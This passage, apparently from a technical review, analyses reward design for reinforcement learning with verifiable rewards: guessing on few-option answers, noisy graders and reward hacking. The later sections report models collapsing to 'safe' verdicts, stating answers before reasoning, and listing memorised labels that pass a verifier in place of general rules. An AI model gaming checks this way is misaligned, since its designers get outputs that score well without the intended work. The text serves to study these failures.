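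Qian and colleagues also gave layout more weight by shrinking the correctness score to a range of −1 to 1 and leaving the layout point unchanged. Accuracy fell by 6.7 points for the smallest model and by 1.2 and 1.6 points for the other two. Rewarding longer reasoning lowered accuracy by 13.0 and 4.1 points for the two Qwen models and raised it by 0.9 points for Llama. The large drops again occurred in the smallest model, whose handling of unsuitable requests is fragile, but overall these results suggest that points for easily learned features seldom help.

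An easy source of points may also explain an odd result from Laskar and colleagues. After reinforcement learning on one dataset, ToolACE, three of the six models got much worse on another, xLAM. The 4-billion-parameter model dropped from 76.6% to 41.4%. In 56% of the ToolACE training examples, making no tool call is the right response and earns the full reward. Every xLAM example needs a call, so a model that had learned to decline too often would do badly there. This is a guess, since the paper doesn't report how often the models declined.

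The model's success rate before training probably matters too, because all-or-nothing scoring produces few updates when success is rare. In *ToolRL*, the smallest Qwen model and the Llama model initially got 16% and 17% of curated calls right. After training, they scored 9.5 and 8.2 points higher overall with additive credit than with all-or-nothing credit. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model started at 43%, and additive credit improved its result by only 1.6 points. Zhang and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter model that did better without partial credit started at 74% or more on synthetic calls.

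The runs with selected prompts also fit this explanation. Choosing prompts of suitable difficulty should produce more groups with both successes and failures, and it narrowed the additive reward's lead over all-or-nothing from 3.8 points to 0.5 on API-Bank and to 2.7 on BFCL. But on API-Bank, the gated reward gained even more from the selection, although it should need this help less.

Two other results don't fit. Liu, Yin and colleagues used the same 7-billion-parameter model as Zhang and colleagues and still found additive credit better than none. In the word-shuffling task, almost no attempts succeeded, and partial credit didn't help. None of these studies varied the starting success rate while holding everything else fixed, for example by training one model separately on easy and hard prompts.

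The lack of a gate doesn't explain why the studies disagree about partial credit. Arguments never earned points on their own in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, so a missing gate can't have caused its poor result for partial credit, and Qian and colleagues got good results without one. A gate may well still improve a reward that gives credit for arguments.

Differences in testing explain some of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested only requests that needed a call. The overall score in *ToolRL* also covers longer conversations and requests that no tool could satisfy, and those unsatisfiable requests produced much of the smallest model's apparent benefit. Both studies measured curated single calls, where the gaps for Qwen models are small. Additive credit led by 1.5 and 2.1 points in one study, and the all-or-nothing reward led by 0.7 and 1.4 points in the other. But the additive reward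 led by 9.2 points on such calls when Liu, Yin and colleagues trained on all prompts, so the choice of test can't explain all of the disagreement.

The amount of data may also matter. Zhang and colleagues had about 17 times as many examples as Qian and colleagues. With that many prompts, there may be enough mixed groups for a model to learn from, even if an all-or-nothing reward wastes most of the rest. None of these studies tested this by training with both kinds of reward on large and small samples of the same data.

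## Why answers with few options can be guessed

A model is very unlikely to write a correct tool call by luck, because it has to get the function name and every argument right. A Copernicus verdict is much easier to guess. There are only three possible verdicts, so a model that never consults the policy will still be right some of the time. The number of distinct answers a task allows is its cardinality. When cardinality is low, much of the reward can go to lucky guesses, meaning correct answers that did not come from sound reasoning.

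### Chance and the commonest label

A model that picks uniformly among $k$ options is right with probability $1/k$. That is half the time for a yes/no question, a third of the time for a three-option Copernicus verdict and 1% of the time with a hundred options.

If some answers are more common than others, a model can score better than uniform random guessing without reasoning. Suppose the right verdict is "yes" for 60% of the Copernicus questions, "no" for 25% and "needs review" for 15%. A model that guesses each label as often as it occurs has an average score of 0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15², or about 0.45. One that always answers "yes" averages 0.60. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* therefore warns against datasets in which one label dominates.

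If a model can't tell the questions apart, GRPO will push it towards the common label. The update raises the probability of "yes" on 60% of the questions and lowers it on the other 40%. Once the model answers "yes" every time, the answers in each group are either all right or all wrong, so the updates stop. The average reward has then risen from 0.33 to 0.60 without the model learning anything about the policy.

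Many answers in some open-ended datasets also come from small sets. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) classed 55.95% of the answers in a 7,500-problem version of MATH as bounded, a category that includes whole numbers from −10 to 10. The share was highest among the easiest problems, at 69.2%.

But the "bounded" category is broad. It includes whole numbers up to 100, which a blind guess would get right only 0.5% of the time. Based on the guess rates that Wang and colleagues list for each type of answer, a model that knew the type and guessed blindly would get about 1.5% of all the problems right. Always answering "2" would score 2.69%. Picking at random among the ten most common answers would score about 2.1%, a tenth of the 20.6% that Wang and colleagues report, which must be the share of problems with any of those ten answers. Blind guessing therefore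 matters little in ordinary mathematics, but it is a large problem in tasks with only a few labels.

### How much of the reward comes from reasoning

Suppose a share $p$ of the model's samples reason soundly and are always right, while the rest guess blindly. Wang and colleagues derive the share of rewarded answers that come from reasoning:

$$\text{share} = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/k}$$

The numerator counts the answers that are right through reasoning, and the denominator adds the lucky guesses. With 20% sound samples, the formula gives:

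| Options | Right by reasoning | Right by guessing | Share of rewarded answers due to reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 33% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 10 | 20% | 8% | 71% |
| 100 | 20% | 0.8% | 96% |

The model reasons equally well in every row, but its average reward is 0.60 with two options and 0.21 with a hundred. GRPO gives every right answer in a group the same advantage, so with two options, two thirds of the answers it reinforces are guesses.

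The share of rewarded answers that come from sound reasoning also depends on how good the model already is. If 80% of the samples contain sound reasoning and the rest are guesses, sound reasoning accounts for 89% of the rewarded answers even with two options. Lucky guesses therefore matter most on hard questions and early in training.

### Noise on questions the model can't solve

On an open-ended question that is far too hard, all eight samples fail and GRPO makes no update. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), a paper on training with hard problems, calls such questions the "dead zone". When there are only a few options, guessing produces some right answers even on a hopeless question, so the model gets an update anyway. By the earlier formula for groups that all succeed or all fail, the probability that eight blind guesses include both right and wrong answers is

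$$1 - \left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^8 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^8$$

| Options | Groups with a mix of right and wrong | Average standard deviation of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 0.46 |
| 4 | 90% | 0.38 |
| 10 | 57% | 0.21 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.03 |

The last column matters because the size of a prompt's update is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores (the Bay and Yearick result described earlier), and that standard deviation can't exceed 0.5. A yes/no question that the model can only guess at therefore gets nearly the largest weight possible.

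When the model guesses, the update makes the right label more likely on that question, which amounts to memorising the answer. It also reinforces the reasoning that came before the lucky guesses, though that reasoning was no better than the reasoning before the unlucky ones. Over enough samples the effects on reasoning cancel out, but each update still includes them.

Grading errors can have the same effect. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) gives the same formula for groups in which every answer is right but the grader rejects some at random. If the grader rejects 10% of them, 57% of groups of eight will have mixed scores, the same share as with blind guesses among ten options.

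Filtering questions by success rate doesn't solve the problem of guessing. DAPO discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, but most groups of guesses on a question with few options are mixed. *DRIFT* (2026), which sorts training problems by difficulty, treats success rates from 20% to 80% as reliably giving GRPO a signal, because at least 83.2% of groups in that range are mixed. A model that guesses blindly among two to five options has a success rate within that range.

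Schumann and Riezler (2025), in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, use a stricter criterion, calling a question solvable only if the model's true success rate is above $1/k$. The true rate is unknown, so they estimate the probability that it is above $1/k$. If all success rates were equally plausible beforehand and $c$ of $G$ samples are right, the rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $1 + c$ and $1 + G - c$. For one right answer in 32 samples on a five-option question, the probability that the question is solvable is 0.6%.

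GRPO nevertheless gives that lone right answer an advantage of √31, about +5.6, the largest possible in a group of 32. Wang and colleagues make the same point with four options and 16 samples. Blind guessing would produce four right answers on average, so a group with only one has done worse than chance. Its right answer still gets almost four times the advantage it would get in a group where half the answers were right.

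Such rare successes also seem to teach less. Schumann and Riezler fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on correct answers from three multiple-choice datasets, grouping the questions by how many of 32 samples were correct. Answers to questions with very few successes improved accuracy less than answers to questions with somewhat more, and the gain then declined as questions became easy. This was supervised fine-tuning, so it measures the answers' value as training examples, not their effect under GRPO.

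### The signal that remains

The signal factor $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$, introduced earlier for grading mistakes, also applies to guessing. If the designer wants sound reasoning, a lucky guess is a false positive, so $\rho^+ = 1/k$. If sound reasoning always leads to the right answer, $\rho^- = 0$. Then

$$J = 1 - \frac{1}{k}$$

With two options, a guess earns 0.5 on average and a soundly reasoned answer earns 1. Subtracting the group's mean removes the 0.5 they share and leaves a difference of 0.5. This difference grows to 0.75 with four options and 0.99 with a hundred. If the designer cares only about the verdict, a lucky guess counts as correct, and the same grader has a $J$ of 1.

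*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that under GRPO, the average advantage of good answers exceeds that of bad ones by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example with 20% sound samples, the gap is 1.02 with two options and 2.44 with a hundred. In the paper's mathematical model, bad answers die out when $J$ is positive, drift in no consistent direction when it is zero and take over when it is negative. Since $1 - 1/k$ is positive for any question with at least two options, guessing should slow learning but not reverse it, provided the guesses are blind.

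Exam designers have long tried to cancel the benefit of guessing. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, a simulation study of medical exams, describes the usual correction, which deducts $1/(n-1)$ of a point for each wrong answer to a question with $n$ options. With five options, a blind guess gains 1 point a fifth of the time and loses 0.25 otherwise, so it averages zero. If the model must always choose an option, this correction has no effect under GRPO, because normalizing rewards within each group gives scores of 1 and −0.25 the same advantages as 1 and 0. The deduction can discourage guessing only if the model may decline to answer and receive a score between those for a wrong and a right answer.

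### Blind guesses and informed ones

A model can often tell which option is likely to be right without solving the problem. *BenchMarker* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives an example with four options: a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model that sees only these options might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. It might also infer that the question is about recycling.

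Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, model both kinds of guess. The probability that flawed reasoning ends in the right answer is

$$(1 - \lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of options and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of blind guessing. The remaining weight goes to informed guessing, which picks the right option with probability $s$. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $s$ is 0.8, flawed reasoning reaches the right answer 52.5% of the time with four options and 45% of the time with ten. Extra options reduce only the contribution from blind guessing, unless they also make the right option harder to spot.

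$s$ can also be below $1/n$, because flawed reasoning may do worse than chance when a wrong option matches a common misconception. In that case $J$ is higher than $1 - 1/n$, and even a question with two options can separate good reasoning from bad.

A model can often guess the right answer from the options alone. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model scored 51% on MMMU-Pro, a test of ten-option questions about images, without seeing the image or the question. Random guessing would score 10%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, prompting without the question gave up to 70% accuracy. The options therefore contain strong clues to the answer, but a model that also sees the question may not rely on them.

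Results from Schumann and Riezler suggest that flawed reasoning reaches the right answer more often than chance when the model sees the full input. They had a language model judge the reasoning behind right answers. The table compares the share it accepted with the share that the blind-guessing formula predicts from each model's accuracy. The first three rows cover mathematics tests answered by Llama 3 1B, and the last two cover questions about where or when a photo was taken, answered by Aya 8B, which accepts images.

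| Task | Options | Accuracy | Predicted share with sound reasoning | Judged sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 5 | 41.9% | 65% | 47.0% |
| MATH | 4 | 45.1% | 59% | 45.7% |
| GSM8K | 6 | 55.6% | 84% | 66.0% |
| Photo location | 4 | 46.4% | 61% | 47.0% |
| Photo year | 3 | 41.9% | 31% | 48.5% |

In four of the five tasks, the share of sound reasoning was lower than blind guessing would imply. On the three mathematics tests, flawed reasoning must have led to the right option at least 28% to 31% of the time, compared with 17% to 25% by chance. Not all of these correct answers were guesses, since a mostly correct calculation with one slip can still point to the right option. The photo-year task showed the opposite result, perhaps because a sensible analysis of a photo can still lead to the wrong year, which the formula assumes cannot happen. The comparison is rough because the judge assessed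 200 questions per task, while the accuracy figures come from 2,000 or more.

Guo and colleagues measured lucky guesses directly by having a language model, and then human checkers, examine 400 pairs of responses. On questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, 24.1% of responses were right despite flawed reasoning when there were two options, compared with 9.5% when there were ten. The rate would have fallen to 4.8% if flawed reasoning had been equally common in both cases and had always ended in a blind guess. Either some of the guesses were informed or the ten-option questions led to more flawed reasoning.

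### Several guessable fields

Asking for more fields makes a complete answer harder to guess. A model that guesses blindly on four yes/no fields gets all of them right one time in 16. Partial credit removes most of this protection. If each correct field earns a quarter of a point, the same guesses score 0.5 on average, as much as guessing on a single yes/no question.

Some exams compromise by using half-point scoring for groups of true/false statements. *The Relation Between Students’ Theoretical Knowledge and Practical Skills in Endodontics*, a study of dental students, describes giving 1 point for marking every statement in a group correctly, 0.5 for a single mistake and nothing otherwise. Blind guessing on a group of four statements earns an average of 0.19 points.

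The table applies these rules to a model that works out all four fields soundly in 20% of its samples and guesses them all in the rest:

| Rule | Average reward for a guess | Share of total reward due to reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All four right | 0.06 | 80% |
| Half-point scoring | 0.19 | 57% |
| A quarter point per field | 0.50 | 33% |

The effect is similar on questions the model can't answer. When it guesses all four fields in all eight samples, the all-or-nothing rule produces an update in 40% of groups, and credit per field produces one in more than 99.9%. A designer who adds partial credit to get more signal from a hard task will get more updates even if the model is only guessing, and so can't judge from the number of updates whether the change helped.

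Partial credit still has an advantage when the model knows some of the fields. If it works out three and guesses the fourth, the all-or-nothing rule gives it nothing half the time, while credit per field gives it at least 0.75, well above the average score for guessing. The arithmetic therefore favors partial credit for fields with many possible values, such as a date or an amount, and favors it least for a set of yes/no fields.

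Uneven labels make guessing easier here too. If "yes" is right 80% of the time for each of four independent fields, always answering "yes" gets all four right 41% of the time, and scores 0.8 on average if the grader gives credit per field.

### Why reward can still favor sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that checking only the final answer is enough to encourage sound reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a soundly reasoned sample is right, $\beta$ the probability that an unsound one is right, and $p$ the share of sound samples. The average reward is then $\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$. Subtracting it and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ gives the average advantages:

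$$\text{sound: } \frac{\alpha - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{\beta - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, sound reasoning has a positive average advantage and unsound reasoning a negative one. When the aim is sound reasoning, $\alpha - \beta$ equals $J$, so this agrees with the result of Rad and colleagues.

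On the yes/no question with 20% sound samples, sound reasoning gets an average advantage of +0.82 and guessing gets −0.20. A correct guess also gets +0.82, but a wrong one gets −1.22. GRPO has no way to detect guesses, but it still discourages guessing because guesses are wrong more often than sound reasoning.

The proof assumes that the group is large enough for the mean and standard deviation of its scores to be close to their expected values, and that the scores aren't all equal. It also uses a simplified version of the GRPO update. The most important assumption is that $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail when a model's biases happen to produce right answers, and that training may then reinforce the flawed reasoning behind those answers.

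The condition can also hold at first and fail later, because $\beta$ is an average over every kind of unsound reasoning. Suppose the model answers a set of four-option questions in three ways. Careful reasoning is right only 80% of the time, perhaps because some reference answers are wrong:

| Method | Share of samples | Right | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reasoning | 20% | 80% | +0.52 |
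| Shortcut based on the options | 30% | 85% | +0.62 |
| Blind guess | 50% | 25% | −0.58 |

The two unsound methods together are right 47.5% of the time, so $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$ and careful reasoning becomes more common. But the shortcut has an even higher advantage. As blind guesses disappear, $\beta$ rises towards 85%. Once it passes 80%, training starts to favor unsound reasoning. Wen and colleagues expect $\beta$ to fall during training, which is plausible if the model has no reliable shortcut.

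Their experiments support the theorem but provide little evidence about tasks with few options. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on mathematics problems, drawing up to 1,024 samples per problem. Given enough attempts, the untrained model solved about as many problems as the trained one. When a right answer counted only if a second model also judged its reasoning correct, the trained model stayed ahead on two years of AIME problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess almost never succeeds. The trained model's advantage was less clear on two easier tests and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

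Wen and colleagues also trained the base model themselves. After 180 steps, it answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. Once every sample in a group has the right answer, GRPO can't discourage the ones with flawed reasoning. When a question has few options, a model with a good shortcut can reach that point without learning to solve the problem.

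Other studies give mixed results on whether reasoning improves along with accuracy. When Schumann and Riezler trained Llama 3 1B on AQuA with Dr. GRPO, the share of right answers that had sound reasoning rose from 47.0% to 63.7%. On the multiple-choice version of MATH, accuracy rose by 17 points while that share stayed near 46%. Right answers with sound reasoning still rose from roughly 21% to 29% of all responses, as the theorem would predict. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), a study of reasoning about images, found that accuracy rose but the share of answers that were both right and consistently reasoned did not. The theorem covers only the training questions, so this result doesn't contradict it, but it limits what a designer can expect on new questions.

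The theorem also doesn't establish whether the model uses the reasoning it writes. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at successive points and measured how much this changed the probability of its final answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle. On 19 of them, the reasoning had less influence on the answer after training, and on 18 it ended up with almost none. Yu and colleagues favored tasks with more than two possible answers, so yes/no guessing can't explain most of this. On the tasks where the written reasoning ended up vague and with little influence, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. Reasoning reliably gained influence only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, presumably because the model couldn't solve those without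 working through them.

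## When guessing becomes reward hacking

Guessing becomes reward hacking when it settles into a habit that scores well without serving the designer's aim. If a model picks its Copernicus verdicts at random, its right guesses have nothing in common except that they match the reference. Training then pushes it towards "yes" on one question and "no" on the next, and it learns nothing it could use on a new question. But if the model answers "yes" whenever a question mentions encryption, because that is usually right in this dataset, the same behavior earns reward on many questions, and each update makes it more likely. Training can strengthen a default label or a habit of skipping the reasoning in the same way.

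### Random errors mostly slow learning

Rad and colleagues tested their theory of noisy rewards by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, with 10,239 problems and eight attempts per group. They ran each program through a set of tests, then flipped some of the results at random before GRPO used them. The untrained model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems at the first attempt. After 1,410 training steps, the averages over five runs were:

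| Signal factor $J$ | Wrong programs rewarded | Right programs refused | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Training helped less as $J$ fell, and when $J$ was below zero, the model lost nearly all the skill it started with. Part of that loss may come from programs that exceeded the length limit, which the trainer scored as failures.

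In the two rows with $J$ at 0.3, rewarding wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones, which is a problem for tasks where lucky guesses count as false positives. The earlier formula for the advantage gap, $J/\sigma$, explains the difference. When the model solves 12.8% of problems, rejecting most correct programs leaves few rewards, so $\sigma$ is about 0.19 and the gap is 1.56. Rewarding most wrong programs raises $\sigma$ to 0.44 and cuts the gap to 0.68. Rad and colleagues instead link the result to their theory of late training, but that theory predicts faster progress when the grader never rejects a correct answer, the opposite of what they observed.

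In their model, training with any positive $J$ eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect grader. At $J = 0.5$, the value for blind guessing on yes/no questions, training would take about twice as long. Two passes through the data were too few to confirm this. The prediction assumes that the trainer uses no KL penalty. With a penalty, the trained model's accuracy settles between its starting value and a perfect score, and a lower $J$ leaves it closer to the starting value. A developer who pays for a fixed number of training steps also gets a less accurate model when learning is slower.

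Other experiments with random errors mostly agree. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which the grader reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a subset of the MATH problems, compared with 75.9% without the errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the grader reversed the rewards on 30% of them, although a $J$ of 0.4 predicts only slower learning.

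Random rewards can even appear to help. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that clipping, which limits how far one update can move the model, amplified the Qwen model's existing tendency to reason in code. Another is that the model had already seen the test problems. If clipping is the cause, rewards that carry no information can still strengthen a model's existing habits.

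Blind guessing alone never lowers $J$ below 0.5, so based on Rad's results it should be tolerable. A shortcut that succeeds nearly as often as sound reasoning can push $J$ much lower, and the model can learn to use that shortcut more.

### False positives that a model can trigger

Egashira and colleagues compared random grading errors with errors that depended on the text of the answer, using the decimal arithmetic task described earlier. Their models began at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a perfect grader. Moderate random errors delayed this progress but hardly changed the final accuracy.

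Gupta and Joshi then made the grader accept any answer that contained a particular word. They report a final accuracy of 85.6% with the perfect grader, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

The two words had different effects because the model did more than insert the rewarded word. To earn the reward for "Certainly", it opened with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. For "python", it wrote a short program and made up the output. In both cases the grader soon accepted almost everything, as it had with the wide numerical tolerance, but with "python" the made-up output also replaced arithmetic the model could already do.

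Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of sampled answers that contain the feature $t$, and $A_i^*$ is the advantage answer $i$ would get from a perfect grader. Suppose the word appears in two answers from the earlier group of eight, which had three right answers. Then $C$ is +1.29 if both are right, +0.26 if one is right and −0.77 if both are wrong.

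They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases in place of the single words. The result depended on how common the phrase was before training and on its conditional advantage:

| Phrase before training | Positive conditional advantage | Negative conditional advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Accuracy levels off too low | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare | Phrase spreads and accuracy levels off | Phrase dies out with little effect |

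A grader's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to how much damage the grader will do. Open-ended tasks have some protection, shown in the bottom right cell, because a model may seldom produce a harmful shortcut by chance. Tasks with few labels have less, because a model choosing among three verdicts will usually write "yes" in a large share of its samples from the start, giving training many examples to reinforce. However, the grader rewards "yes" only on questions where it is the right verdict, while "python" earned reward on every question. How far a default label spreads therefore depends on how often it is right and on how well the model could do by reasoning.

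Across the 58 studies they survey, Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that a model can learn to produce tend to cause plateaus or collapse. Errors tied to particular questions, which no general habit can exploit, tend to do limited or gradual damage. For example, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines programming tests that accidentally accept some wrong programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, these tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2, and the false positives did not increase over 800 steps.

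The evidence for this pattern is narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and several central results come from a single run or a single pairing of model and grader.

### Collapse to one label

In software vulnerability detection, a reward can favor one of two labels even when both are equally common. The model reads code and decides whether it contains a security flaw. In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on pairs of C or C++ functions, one with a known flaw and one with that flaw repaired, so a model that always answers "safe" is right half the time.

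One of the rewards Li and colleagues used required the model to identify the type of flaw in the code, such as a buffer overflow, and gave +1 for success and −1 for failure. Performance dropped sharply during training because the model learned to call nearly all code safe. They explain that naming the right type of flaw is much harder than saying "safe".

A short calculation shows how strong this incentive can be. Let $v$ be the probability that the code is flawed, as far as the model can tell, and $q$ the probability that it names the right type if so. The answer "safe" is right with probability $1 - v$, and a reported flaw is right with probability $vq$. Reporting a flaw therefore earns more only if

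$$v > \frac{1}{1 + q}$$

In a sample of answers from Qwen3-4B before this training, only 11.6% of the correct reports of a flaw also gave the right type. With $q$ at 0.116, the model would need to be 90% sure of a flaw before reporting one raised its expected reward.

GRPO adds to the imbalance. Suppose the model reports a flaw in half its answers and, when it does, names the type correctly 11.6% of the time. On repaired code, half its answers are right, so 99% of groups of eight answers have mixed scores and push it towards "safe". On flawed code, only 5.8% of its answers are right, so about 62% of groups contain no right answer and provide no push in the other direction. *VulnLLM-R* (2025), a report on another model for the same task, suggests this is why its model learned what it calls "lazy behavior".

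Li and colleagues also tried a simpler reward, +1 for a correct yes/no verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. *VULPO* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning for this task typically scores only the final prediction. The simpler reward treats both labels equally, but the model still performed worse than before reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model being rewarded for correct verdicts based on wrong reasons.

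In 138 of 400 answers, Qwen3-4B correctly reported a flaw, but 122 of those answers named the wrong type. Of the 16 that named the right type, nine described an unrelated cause. About eight of the 122 did identify the real cause, if the paper's percentage refers to that group. On that reading, only about 15 of the 138 answers explained the flaw correctly, but a reward for the verdict alone would have reinforced all 138.

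These answers came from the model before training, so they show what the reward would reinforce, not what the model learned. Li and colleagues also judge their models by whether they find the actual cause. The model trained on verdicts may therefore have improved at giving verdicts while getting worse at explaining them.

Qwen3-4B also favoured one answer before any training. In 87.6% of the pairs, it failed to find the known flaw in either version of the code. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 79.7%, and MARCO, an earlier method that uses GRPO with a reward for the verdict, reduced it to 85.5%. These figures include answers that reported some other flaw, so they aren't simply the share of "safe" verdicts. But they suggest that a model that calls everything safe after training may not have changed much.

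A yes/no reference answer doesn't always lead to collapse. *RH-Detect* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO to detect reward hacking in records of other models' work. The model gave a probability from 0 to 100 instead of a yes/no verdict, and its reward depended on that number. The average reward stayed between about 0.7 and 0.8 over 588 steps, and the answers did not drift towards either extreme. We can't conclude that asking for a probability prevented a collapse, because the task and data also differed from those used in vulnerability detection.

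### Right answers without the intended work

A model can keep using all the labels and still stop doing the work the designer intended. *Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, on 10,178 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. A response earned 1 point for the right letter and 0 for a wrong one, and lost a point if it lacked separate sections for thinking and for the answer.

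The model first learned the required layout and then began to reason more concisely. Later it started opening the thinking section with statements like "The correct answer is C", followed by a brief justification. When the team penalized this, the model revealed its answer early in other ways. It then wrote its reasoning before the thinking section. Finally, it returned to short reasoning inside the thinking section, although some answers still showed the earlier patterns.

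Zhang, Liu and colleagues call it reward hacking both when the model answers before giving its justification and when it puts its reasoning in the wrong section. The label fits the early answers better, because a justification written after the answer can't have helped produce it, whereas the misplaced reasoning still came before the answer.

They suggest that the model answers early because the prompt lists all the options, and note that earlier work on mathematics and programming had not reported this behavior. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training on the same questions without options. Answering early did little obvious harm to accuracy. The trained model matched supervised fine-tuning on the exam questions and beat it by about eight points on a separate set of health questions. The habit might therefore be acceptable to a designer who needs only the right letter, but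 not to one who needs a diagnosis that a doctor can follow.

In other tasks, the model can earn full reward without doing the main part of the task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and labels each one as going east or west. The model has to write a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The grader applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks the resulting labels.

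A model can pass this check by copying the answers from the prompt (train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east, and so on). The list gets every label right but can't classify a new train. To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars and applied the model's rule again. Renaming breaks a list of the old names but doesn't affect a general rule.

The table shows how often some of the models used this shortcut on 250 puzzles of medium difficulty and 250 hard ones:

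| Model | Shortcuts, medium | Shortcuts, hard | Hard puzzles solved with a general rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 nano | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 1% |

Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained with verifiable rewards. None of the models they classed as trained without such rewards used it, but neither did OLMo-3 32B, which was trained with them. They also had to make assumptions about how OpenAI trained its models. GPT-5 nano produced about three quarters of the shortcuts in the study. Higher effort settings made the shortcut more common in GPT-5 mini, which never used it at the lowest setting.

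Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original grader and one with a grader that checked the rule on renamed trains. With the original grader, the training reward kept rising after about step 250 while the score on renamed trains levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The copy trained with renaming developed no such gap.

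Some of GPT-5's lists looked like rules, so a person skimming the answers would be more likely to miss them. One was, in effect, "a train goes east if it has car 0_1, or car 10_1", with more cars listed in between. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to hide the shortcut. But their grader also accepts undisguised lists, and the prompt asks for a rule, which alone could explain the format.

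Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, studied a task with a numerical answer. The model had to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list, meaning the longest increasing sequence that can be left after deleting numbers from the list. For the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, it is 335, 452, 606, which has length 3. The lists had 5 to 16 numbers, so the length was always small.

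Alam and Rastogi rewarded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only for the right length. After a few updates, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave short final answers. When they took the most common of 256 answers to each test problem, the length was right 58% of the time, but the numbers themselves were right only about 8% of the time.

They also found that simple features of each list predicted the trained model's answers well ($R^2 = 0.74$, where 1 is a perfect prediction), but not the untrained model's. They take this as a sign that the model relies on surface patterns. This is weaker evidence than the gap between 58% and 8%, because some of the features come from algorithms that solve the task, so a model that had learned to solve the task would also give predictable answers. Models that earned reward only for the exact numbers were just as predictable.

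The same kind of reward worked much better on a second task, choosing as many non-overlapping activities as possible from a timetable. The reward depended only on the number of activities, again a small whole number, yet the share of test problems with exactly the right schedule by majority vote rose from 0.4% to 34%. So a small set of possible answers doesn't by itself stop a model from learning to solve the problem.

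### When the explanation did not produce the answer

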